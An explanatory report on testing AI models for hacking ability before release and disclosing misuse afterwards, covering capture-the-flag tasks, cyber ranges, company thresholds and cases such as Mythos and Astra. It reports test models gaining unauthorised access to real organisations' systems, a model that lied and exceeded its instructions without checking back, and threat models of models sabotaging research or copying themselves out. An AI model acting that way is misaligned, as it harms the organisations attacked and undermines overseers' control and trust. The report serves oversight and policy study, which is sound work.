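# Testing AI models for dangerous hacking ability before release, and disclosing misuse afterwards

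## What are pre-release evaluation and post-incident disclosure?

Pre-release evaluation means testing an AI model before customers or the public can use it. The tester is either the model's developer or an outsider the developer invites. Post-incident disclosure means publicly reporting harm or unauthorised access that involved a model. A developer can learn from its own tests that a model is dangerous, or it can find out later, sometimes from outside researchers, victims or reporters.

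The models concerned are general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. They write text and code, and with suitable software they can also operate a computer, running programs, reading the results and trying again. These abilities make them useful programmers and also allow some of them to break into computer systems.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Companies also run these evaluations for biological and chemical weapons, but hacking has fewer physical obstacles. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that someone who gets sophisticated laboratory advice from a model may still lack the biological materials, whereas a whole cyber operation takes place online. It also distinguishes danger from disobedience, since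 a model can be dangerous by doing exactly what a criminal asks.

### The life of a model, and who knows what

Developers train a model on enormous quantities of data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and then refine it on narrower tasks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The model learns its abilities from examples rather than having engineers program them, so developers can only guess how well it hacks until someone tests it. Companies test a model before release because "we don't yet know what it is capable of", as Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

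A model's first users are often the developer's own staff, and few people outside the company may know at that point that the model exists. Testing does not always come before this internal use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before a model spreads through the company rather than after.

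The evaluators may be the developer's employees or a third-party evaluator, meaning a tester outside the developer, such as a government institute or a nonprofit. One such nonprofit, METR, takes no payment for its risk assessments but does accept access to models from the companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* reports that it has also tested some models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, without any company involvement. Evaluators try to get the model's best performance by using good tools, careful prompts, a large computing budget and repeated attempts, which is called elicitation. They may also switch off the safeguards, which are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits a developer uses to stop misuse, so that they can measure what the model itself can do. When they finish, only the developer and its invited testers know the scores.

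The developer then compares the scores with its safety framework, a published policy on which abilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a restricted release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve frameworks, nine of them with thresholds. Only seven state an intention to elicit a model's full ability, which is a little worrying, since a threshold doesn't help if inadequate testing underestimates the model.

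When a developer releases a model, it publishes a system card, sometimes called a model card, describing the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The developer decides what the card includes. For most organisations whose networks the model could help someone attack, the card is the first detailed information they get about how well the model can hack.

Some users will then try to use the model for crime. The developer may find out if its monitoring flags the account, while the victim may notice a break-in but be unable to tell whether a person or a model typed the commands. According to Bengio and colleagues, one developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. An outsider could hardly have produced that percentage, because the developer holds the record of who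 asked the model for what.

Developers lack even that record for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because copies run on other people's machines, where the developer can neither monitor nor withdraw them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced models, depending on the ability, and links powerful open-weight models to many misuse incidents. An ability that a closed model shows in testing this year may well appear next year in an open-weight model that no developer can control.

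Disclosure is the last step, and it may not happen. The disclosure lag is the time between the start of the harmful activity and the first public account of it. A company that publishes within days of noticing the activity may therefore still have a lag of months.

### What a hacking test looks like

The most common exercise is the capture-the-flag task, in which the solver must retrieve a hidden piece of text from a practice system. For example, a tester might build a small website with a deliberate weakness and hide a line of random letters on the machine that runs it. The tester then gives the model the site's address and tells it to find the line. The model succeeds if it returns the right letters, which a program can check instantly. The tasks are easy to repeat, and testers can grade them by difficulty from beginner to expert.

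It is also narrow, since each task tests one or two skills. For longer attacks, testers use a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model must work through many steps in order. The UK government's AI Security Institute built one called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to attack, from first looking around to controlling the whole network. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that month, was the first model to finish the range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. Institute staff found that a later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10, so a result applies to the version tested and can go out of date without a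 new product appearing.

A range is still easier to attack than most real companies. This one has no defenders watching the network, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. A range can also become saturated, which means that models score so high on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. Developers then typically write harder versions or look for new tasks, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report that defines saturation this way and comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The AI Security Institute warned in its April account that ranges without defences were approaching saturation.

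### Why the same skill serves both sides

Hacking ability is "dual-use" because the skill of finding flaws helps both people who want to exploit them and people who want to repair them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives an example in which the prompt casts the model as an expert security tester and asks it to list the vulnerabilities in a piece of code. The released version of GPT-4, with its safeguards in place, lists five weaknesses and suggests a remedy for each. The list would be useful to both the code's owner and an attacker, and nothing in the request shows which of them wrote it.

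The stakes are higher with zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Whoever finds one first has an advantage, and models have become good at finding them. CSIS reports that in a contest run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. Attackers as well as defenders could have used the knowledge of those flaws, whereas the patches are useful only to defenders.

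A developer therefore cannot make a model safe just by having it refuse every question about security. Bengio and colleagues point out that this would hamper defenders. They add that organisations such as hospitals and power companies need assurance that a tool is reliable before they adopt it, while attackers do not have to wait. Some developers have responded by limiting certain products to vetted organisations. For the same reason, a high score in a hacking test does not settle whether release would do more harm than good. That depends a good deal on who gets the model first and how quickly defenders can act on what it finds.

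### Misuse and test incidents

A model can harm the outside world through misuse or through a test incident. Misuse is harmful use of a released model by a customer or other outsider. A test incident is an event in which a model under evaluation reaches or damages real systems outside the test. Press coverage can easily confuse the two, since in both cases an AI model gets into someone else's computer, but they leave different evidence, held by different parties.

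In a misuse case, someone intends harm. Evidence may be with the developer, on the victim's network and with security researchers who study the attacker's tools. The developer, the victim or the researchers can raise the alarm, though none of them may have the full picture. A test incident involves no customer and possibly no malice. Evaluators ask the model to carry out an attack as an exercise, perhaps with the release safeguards off, and the attack hits a real system. The developer or its testing contractor has a transcript of every step, but if neither reads it, the victim has to detect the attack without help.

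On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own records of 141,006 test runs, and by the following day it had found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published on 30 July, and neither had detected anything. It disclosed the cases quickly, six days after finding them. But the disclosure lag for the earliest case, which dated from April, was about three months or more, and the evidence was in Anthropic's records throughout.

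Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened. That may be true, and it is a reason to be cautious about using such cases to predict what customers will do. But the cases are relevant to how far the public can rely on a company to search its own records, because this search began only in response to a competitor's disclosure.

### How the practice grew up

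GPT-4 is an early and unusually well-documented case of outside testing. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and began recruiting external experts that month to test it. It recruited more than 50 before releasing the model in March 2023. Contracted cybersecurity specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in a program if the code was short enough to process at once, but did poorly at turning those flaws into working attacks. It was better at drafting deceptive emails. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was no improvement on existing hacking tools for finding and exploiting weaknesses.

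The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself to new machines and gather money and computing power on its own. In preliminary tests, it could not. But the centre never had the final version, which OpenAI acknowledged was better in some of the areas that had limited earlier versions. OpenAI released the model even though its own system card said that a reliable judgement would need further experiments on the final version.

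More system cards followed. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) cites five from 2023 and 2024. ("Red teaming" is testing in which people act as attackers.) According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, in 2024 the company used more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries for GPT-4o and gave them access to successive versions of the model during development.

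METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks a little later, in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. Governments took an interest in November at a summit at Bletchley Park, where four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, three of the four had reportedly not yet given the UK institute the promised access by late April 2024.

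At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They undertook to assess severe risks before deployment, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and publish a framework by the following summit, in France. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all. The commitments are voluntary and mostly concern what happens before release. They include no explicit promise to publicly report harm after it occurs; the closest provision is an undertaking "to work toward information sharing".

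Only three of the sixteen, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had detailed policies at the time, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By December 2025 twelve companies had published such policies, and California has since required the largest developers to do so by law. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish a full framework, although both had signed at Seoul (Z.ai under its old name, Zhipu). It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Companies can easily revise their frameworks, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, five of them from 2026.

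Regular hacking tests are more recent than the frameworks. The AI Security Institute has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, at first by little more than questioning them in a chat window. Anthropic says its cybersecurity evaluations began in February 2025, when it ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. At that point, no model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks. Fourteen months later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

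## Why test a model before release instead of waiting for incidents?

There are good reasons to test a model for hacking ability before releasing it. The alternative is to release it after light testing, monitor how people use it and add safeguards when something goes wrong. Companies fix plenty of ordinary software this way, and real use does turn up problems that nobody thought to test for.

### The case for testing first

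A developer's mistake mostly harms people who aren't its customers. In a January 2025 essay, METR compares AI with cars, toys and medical devices, where testing before sale mainly protects the person who uses the product. Someone who buys a car accepts some risk in return for having it, but a hospital whose network is attacked by a criminal using a model never agreed to that risk and may never have used the model. The developer earns revenue from the model but doesn't bear the hospital's loss, so market pressure alone probably won't make the developer careful enough.

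Some releases are also irreversible. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on servers it controls. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed an export restriction on Anthropic's Mythos and its public version, Fable 5, restricting all access to both until the department lifted it 18 days later, according to *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from the Washington think tank AEI. Nobody could cut off access to an open-weight model this way after its release. Even withdrawing a hosted model only prevents further attacks and doesn't return stolen data.

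The developer also has to choose safeguards before it gives anyone access, and it can't choose well without knowing what the model can do. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and the copying of AI models to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had to decide which requests to divert before release, and without tests it would have been guessing. Diverting too few would help attackers, while diverting too many would hinder legitimate users. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, acknowledged that some legitimate scientific and security work could end up with the weaker model.

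Finally, incident reports include only what someone noticed. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic reached in July 2026 about incidents in its own testing had detected anything. If victims noticed one in ten AI-assisted break-ins, and someone worked out that a model was involved in one in ten of those, a developer waiting for three reports would wait through about 300 break-ins. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so a month without reports after release could mean either that the model is harmless or that people misusing it have avoided detection.

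The argument for testing before release is strongest for open-weight models and weakest for a hosted model that a developer gives to a few known customers under close monitoring. In that case, releasing the model is a reasonable way to learn things that tests miss. The argument also assumes that a test will reveal a dangerous ability if the model has one, and a bad test could be worse than none if it reassures people.

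### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic acted on this reasoning in April 2026. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for public release, as Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* recounts, and gave it to vetted organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's launch page, *Project Glasswing*, lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

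Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers to give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers had a model that could find the same ones. At launch, more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and Anthropic withheld their details. The independent developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction on the day it was announced, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*.

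Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 reports that some 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software within about six weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Repairs to open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, went much more slowly. By the same date, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 75. It attributed the slow pace partly to timing, since by convention maintainers get 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw. It also admitted that Mythos Preview was adding to the work of overworked maintainers, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down.

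The share of flaws patched has not improved much since. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws across 680 open-source projects by 2 November and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%, compared with 14% in May. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because the May figure covers only serious flaws and the November figure covers all flaws found by Anthropic's various models. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement. Even so, most of the reported flaws appear to be unpatched nearly seven months after the launch.

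Restricting a model reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but evidently people outside the vetted list can still get access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published two weeks after the model was announced, reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got access to Mythos on the day of the announcement and used it regularly afterwards. The group reportedly did not use it for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

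The head start for defenders lasted nine weeks. In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos. That left little time to develop what Anthropic had called "far stronger safeguards", though it had presumably started on them earlier. Penn told Axios that outsiders had taken part in adversarial testing before the release. Anthropic had made general release conditional on safeguards, not on how many flaws people had patched.

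Testing still made a difference. If Anthropic had released the model in April without knowing what it could do, attackers would have had it on the same day as Mozilla. Nine weeks gave companies with paid security staff useful time to fix their own code, but was far too little for volunteers.

### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI has changed its plans for two models after testing them. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, the top level in its safety framework. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, a model reaches that level if it can find zero-day vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and build working attacks that exploit them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets given only a general goal.

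The test led OpenAI to delay Astra's release and strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI paused some internal work on the model and introduced isolated test environments and wider monitoring, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It launched the model in September as GPT-6 Astra, after strengthening what it describes as protections against harmful hacking, whether a user asks for it or the model does it unprompted.

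Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was not released. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to exceed its instructions without checking back. Exceeding instructions is a bigger problem if people intend to leave a model unsupervised, and OpenAI had expected this one to work much better without human assistance, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited by Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

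The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was alignment, meaning how the model tends to behave, not its score on a hacking test. The case shows that a test can stop a release late and at real commercial cost, but it doesn't show that companies will cancel a model because it is too good at breaking into computers. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal reported it the same day, so the public might otherwise have learned of it later or not at all.

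### The objection that release is too late

OpenAI had already been running GPT-6.1 Astra internally when it shelved the model. METR's essay is about the dangers at that stage, and a test just before release comes too late for all of them. Thieves could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it without safeguards. An employee could secretly misuse it. The model itself might pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company.

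METR also raises consent, and extends the argument to unreleased models because the public can hardly object to the risks of a model that a company has kept secret. It points out that societies require precautions from people who study dangerous pathogens long before anyone applies the research. METR also argues that training is harder to reverse than release, because a company can withdraw a hosted model, but somebody can steal the weights once they exist. It therefore wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, forecast the abilities of models they have not yet built, and secure the weights before training anything more powerful.

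This objection looked much stronger after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, in which OpenAI's testing itself caused the harm. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" (quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). He argued that a clever model with the wrong goals would already do damage in training or internal tests.

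OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. After the incident, it paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting the main one on 28 August. Astra and similar models now have to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, proposes that developers be required to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, before continuing it. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. These are OpenAI's own descriptions of its practice, but the change is notable because METR had named OpenAI's framework in 2025 as an example of too much attention to release.

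Hobbhahn's sentence is too strong if it is meant to cover misuse. Most criminals can't use a closed model until its developer releases it. METR itself accepts that testing before release can prevent outside users from committing cybercrime with a model, and calls such testing "likely a necessary measure". Models also change between internal use and release, as GPT-4 did, so testing a model before internal use can't replace testing it before release.

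Outside testers also face a practical obstacle. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies voluntarily let evaluators use their private models, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with those companies. Access during training is a bigger favour to ask for.

### Resilience first

Other critics doubt that any checkpoint inside an AI company should be the main defence. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, keeping one model away from attackers mostly delays the problem, and society should prepare to withstand attacks by anyone who has such models. They favour many kinds of defence, including alignment, and say resilience "must become central" because it is now the most neglected.

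Resilience to hacking comes mostly from routine security work. Anthropic's May update recommends faster patching, secure default settings, more than one proof of identity at login, and full records of network activity. These measures help regardless of which AI model an attacker uses, or whether they use one at all.

Tests can also be a poor guide to what happens after release. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a sepsis-prediction tool that did well in its developer's internal validation but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A hacking test could similarly overstate or understate the danger, because real networks and criminals differ from the ones testers imagine.

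Others have applied this view to Mythos. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases may concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies and draw money and political attention away from repairing weak infrastructure. The University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* discusses a White House proposal to vet models before release the way regulators approve drugs. It calls the instinct "understandable" but, as its title indicates, describes a bigger problem in the defences.

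The patching record supports these critics. Since April, the slow part of the work has been fixing flaws rather than finding them. If open-weight models really trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, holding back a model gives defenders roughly that much extra time at most. After seven months, maintainers had fixed only about an eighth of the reported open-source flaws. More money for maintainers might well have done more good than a longer restriction.

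But defenders also need to know what to prepare for. Project Glasswing was itself a resilience programme, and it existed because Anthropic had learned before release what the model could do. Without that finding, the partners would have had no special reason to search their code that spring.

### Warnings as marketing

When a developer warns that its own model is dangerous, it also advertises the model. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, recalls a rumour on Capitol Hill that Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were a sales technique. Thallam does not claim to know whether they were, and allows that an engineer may sincerely believe a model is a remarkable threat. But that claim is "neither refutable nor provable beforehand", so everyone else depends on the people best placed to know, who work for the company.

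The security expert Schneier (2026) is harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", says it is untrue that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding details. One reader fairly replied that Schneier could not know the claim was untrue without the same missing data, though this reply leaves the public no better informed.

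Thallam's point holds for the claim that an unrestricted release would lead to disaster, which nobody could have proved in April without releasing the model. But it is wrong about the model's ability to find serious flaws, which outsiders can check. The AI Security Institute tested the model on its cyber ranges. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the flaws that Anthropic's models reported and confirmed 94% as real, although Anthropic had engaged those firms. These checks don't settle whether Mythos was better than every rival, which Schneier disputes.

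Anthropic has also made some of its claims easier to check later. The dashboard includes a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint for each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The fingerprint does not reveal anything about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. The dates in the ledger still come from Anthropic's own records.

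Anthropic's warning also had drawbacks for the company. It delayed general release by nine weeks, and the US government became much more interested in controlling its models. This is fairly weak evidence that Anthropic wanted more than publicity, which it could have sought in less damaging ways. A reputation for having the most powerful model may be worth more than nine weeks of sales, and an honest warning can also be good marketing.

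### Which views fit together

METR's position is compatible with testing before release, as METR says. A developer can test a model before staff use it widely and again before customers do. The Hugging Face incident shows that the test itself can be dangerous. A model that may be able to break into real systems needs strict containment during testing, and testing earlier makes that containment more urgent.

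However, METR's proposals would make the marketing problem worse. METR wants companies to be more open about dangerous abilities in unreleased models, and the public would be even less able to check those announcements than it was with Mythos. METR proposes scrutiny by independent experts, which would also address much of Thallam's complaint. The marketing objection is a good reason not to rely on a developer's word, but it would be an odd reason for the developer to test less.

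The case for resilience holds up best against the other objections. A hospital with good backups is safer whether the attacker bought access to a model, stole it or downloaded it, and patching a real flaw is worthwhile even if the company that found it exaggerated. Thallam similarly says that whether Mythos lived up to its publicity turned out not to matter for making the world safer.

The harder disagreement is about restricting access. Someone who expects models like Mythos to be widely available within a year can support a short restriction that gives defenders time, but will have trouble justifying a long one, especially if it leaves a few dozen large organisations with better tools than everyone else. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may favour defenders, and asks governments to support evaluation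 before release, learning from incidents and stronger defences together. OpenAI has an interest in this programme because it sells tools that defenders would use, but the combination is still sensible if someone pays for the repairs.

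## What would an adequate cyber evaluation before release involve?

An evaluation has three stages: choosing which attacks to worry about, testing the model, and deciding whether to release it. The most detailed public guidance is the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which draws on discussions among experts from the Forum's six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Much of the advice on how to run the tests therefore comes from the companies that have to pass them. Guidance from independent researchers covers mostly the same elements.

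### The threat model

A threat model describes who might attack, what they would attack and how. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which someone without technical expertise uses an AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.

The next step is to work out what the attacker lacks. CSIS compares each attacker's existing money, skills, staff and access to a partly built ladder, to which a model may add rungs. A gang that can sell stolen data but has no good programmers could gain a lot from a model that writes code, while a spy agency with hundreds of programmers might gain very little from it.

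Evaluators find the missing steps by splitting an attack into stages, which security specialists call a kill chain. Public catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK list the methods attackers use. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to look for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers tend to get stuck. It recommends studying past disasters such as the NotPetya malware of 2017, consulting experts and running tabletop exercises. A model that writes excellent phishing emails adds little danger if attackers never had trouble writing them.

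The Forum also wants developers to state their assumptions, including the attacker's skill and resources and the kinds of flaw they are considering. This is useful mainly because it lets other people challenge specific assumptions. Developers then have to revise the threat model as criminals change their methods.

Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the easiest attacks. If a model can't help a beginner with a basic attack, it is unlikely to be dangerous in more advanced ones. This saves a lot of testing, but it works only for weak models. Their whole template is for what they call an inability argument, which holds that a model could not do serious harm even without safeguards. A developer can't make that argument for a model like Mythos Preview or Astra, and has to show instead that the safeguards work.

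The template also separates familiar attacks from new kinds that AI might make possible. Evaluators can list and test for the familiar ones, but they can't write tests for attacks nobody has thought of. For those, the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for revising the safety argument if a new kind of attack appears.

Company threat models also have gaps. The Forum acknowledges that its members' frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who may need a model's help least but could do the most damage with it. A developer that asks only whether its model can break into a well-defended company would also miss weaker targets. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a US congressional subcommittee that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government may not have been worth a skilled attacker's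 effort in the past, and that automation will probably change this.

### The capability threshold

A threshold could be based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to hacking ability. It could also be based on risk, such as the yearly probability of a disaster, which is what people care about but nobody can estimate reliably. Most companies compromise by using capability thresholds, and a few describe outcomes, such as the takeover of a certain kind of network. Goemans and colleagues also prefer a threshold in words, because current methods aren't precise enough to justify a number.

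The Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026. The table paraphrases them and leaves out Microsoft's two lower levels.

| Company | Cyber threshold, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help, beyond what public research and tools offer, that lets a moderately skilled attacker discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new zero-day exploits, writing complex malware or running large intrusions that are hard to detect |
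| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Three outcomes: automated takeover of a company-sized network that follows best security practice; automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them; widespread economic damage from fraud and scams on a large scale |
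| Microsoft | High: meaningful help for attackers of low to medium skill in highly disruptive or destructive attacks. Critical: meaningful help for a low-skilled attacker in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or new and effective strategies for an expert, well-funded attacker against hardened targets |
| OpenAI | High: removes bottlenecks to attacks on a larger scale, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Critical: finds and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |

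OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for models that reach the High capability level, and during development as well for models that reach Critical.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions have changed since January. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for hacking. Anthropic probably removed the cyber entry when it rewrote the whole policy in February. If so, its main safety policy had no threshold for the danger that led it to withhold Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic does cover hacking in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet a Californian law. The framework uses tiers to assess cyber ability along with other catastrophic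 risks.

In May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. By 18 August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI cited the existing framework when it rated Astra Critical, the highest level, which none of its earlier models had reached. Rewriting the framework is reasonable after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but it will make Astra's rating harder to compare with those of later models.

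### Help for beginners, and attacks without people

The Forum sees an emerging consensus on two dangers. One is a model that significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. Many would-be attackers currently lack the skill to do much harm. The other is a model that carries out a whole attack without human intervention. A human attacker can manage only a few break-ins at a time, while software could run a great many at once, day and night.

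Developers agree less about beginners than they seem to. In the wording that the Forum collected, only Amazon and Microsoft specify how skilled the attacker is, and Amazon describes someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. OpenAI's High level is about automation. A critic in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called that level vague and pointed out that models might help human hackers enormously well before they automate anything. The same critic thought the Critical level sounded extremely high, but wasn't very worried about misuse of hosted models, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the developer could withdraw the model, an argument that holds only if people do notice.

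Companies write that a model must give "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the Forum concedes that developers have to judge how much that is. In a hypothetical trial, 10 out of 100 beginners succeed at a practice attack with ordinary search tools, and 20 out of another 100 succeed when they also have a model. The developer could truthfully report that the model doubled the success rate, or that 80% of beginners failed even with its help. The table does not specify which of these results matters.

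The Forum also treats whose gain to count as an open question. A model might slightly raise each of a hundred thousand beginners' chances of a successful attack, or it might enable one competent group to carry out an enormous one. The Forum finds little agreement on what "best practice" security means, although several thresholds depend on that definition.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a more exact sample threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. A model reaches it if, with good elicitation, it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, at a cost comparable to or lower than the expert's. METR offers this as an illustration rather than a recommendation, and the eight-hour figure is arbitrary. But two evaluators testing the same model could at least agree on whether it had reached the threshold.

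### What each kind of test can show

Question sets are the easiest tests to run. Evaluators ask a model multiple-choice or open questions about security and often have a program mark the answers, so they can compare many models quickly. A very low score is some evidence that a model can't help much, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger, because knowing how attacks work isn't the same as carrying one out, and the model may have seen the questions during training. Meserole told the subcommittee that many public cyber benchmarks, including practical ones, were approaching saturation.

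Capture-the-flag tasks require the model to act, so success is better evidence of ability. But the tester tells the model exactly what to look for, whereas a real attacker must decide what is worth attacking and often doesn't know whether a weakness exists. Solutions to many older tasks are on the internet, so a model may succeed from memory. Companies also give their models different tools, which makes their results hard to compare.

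Evaluators can also use a cyber range to see whether a model recovers from its mistakes. The range can include several kinds of machine, internal barriers and realistic security controls. Even without defenders, this makes it the automated test closest to the autonomous attacks that companies worry about. Building a range takes far more work than writing questions, and the results apply only to the kinds of network it includes.

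In expert red-teaming, security specialists probe the model by hand. They can follow up surprising answers and find abilities that no list of tasks includes. However, the results depend on who the specialists are and how long they have. If two skilled people fail to get anything dangerous from a model in a week, a third may still succeed. Red-teaming also doesn't produce a score that can be compared with last year's model.

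A controlled trial, often called an uplift study, is the only method that directly measures how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly split participants into a group that has the model and a group that has only existing resources, such as search engines, and compare their results. Participants can't attack real targets such as hospitals, so they work on substitutes. They also get a clear goal and a working setup, which real criminals have to arrange for themselves.

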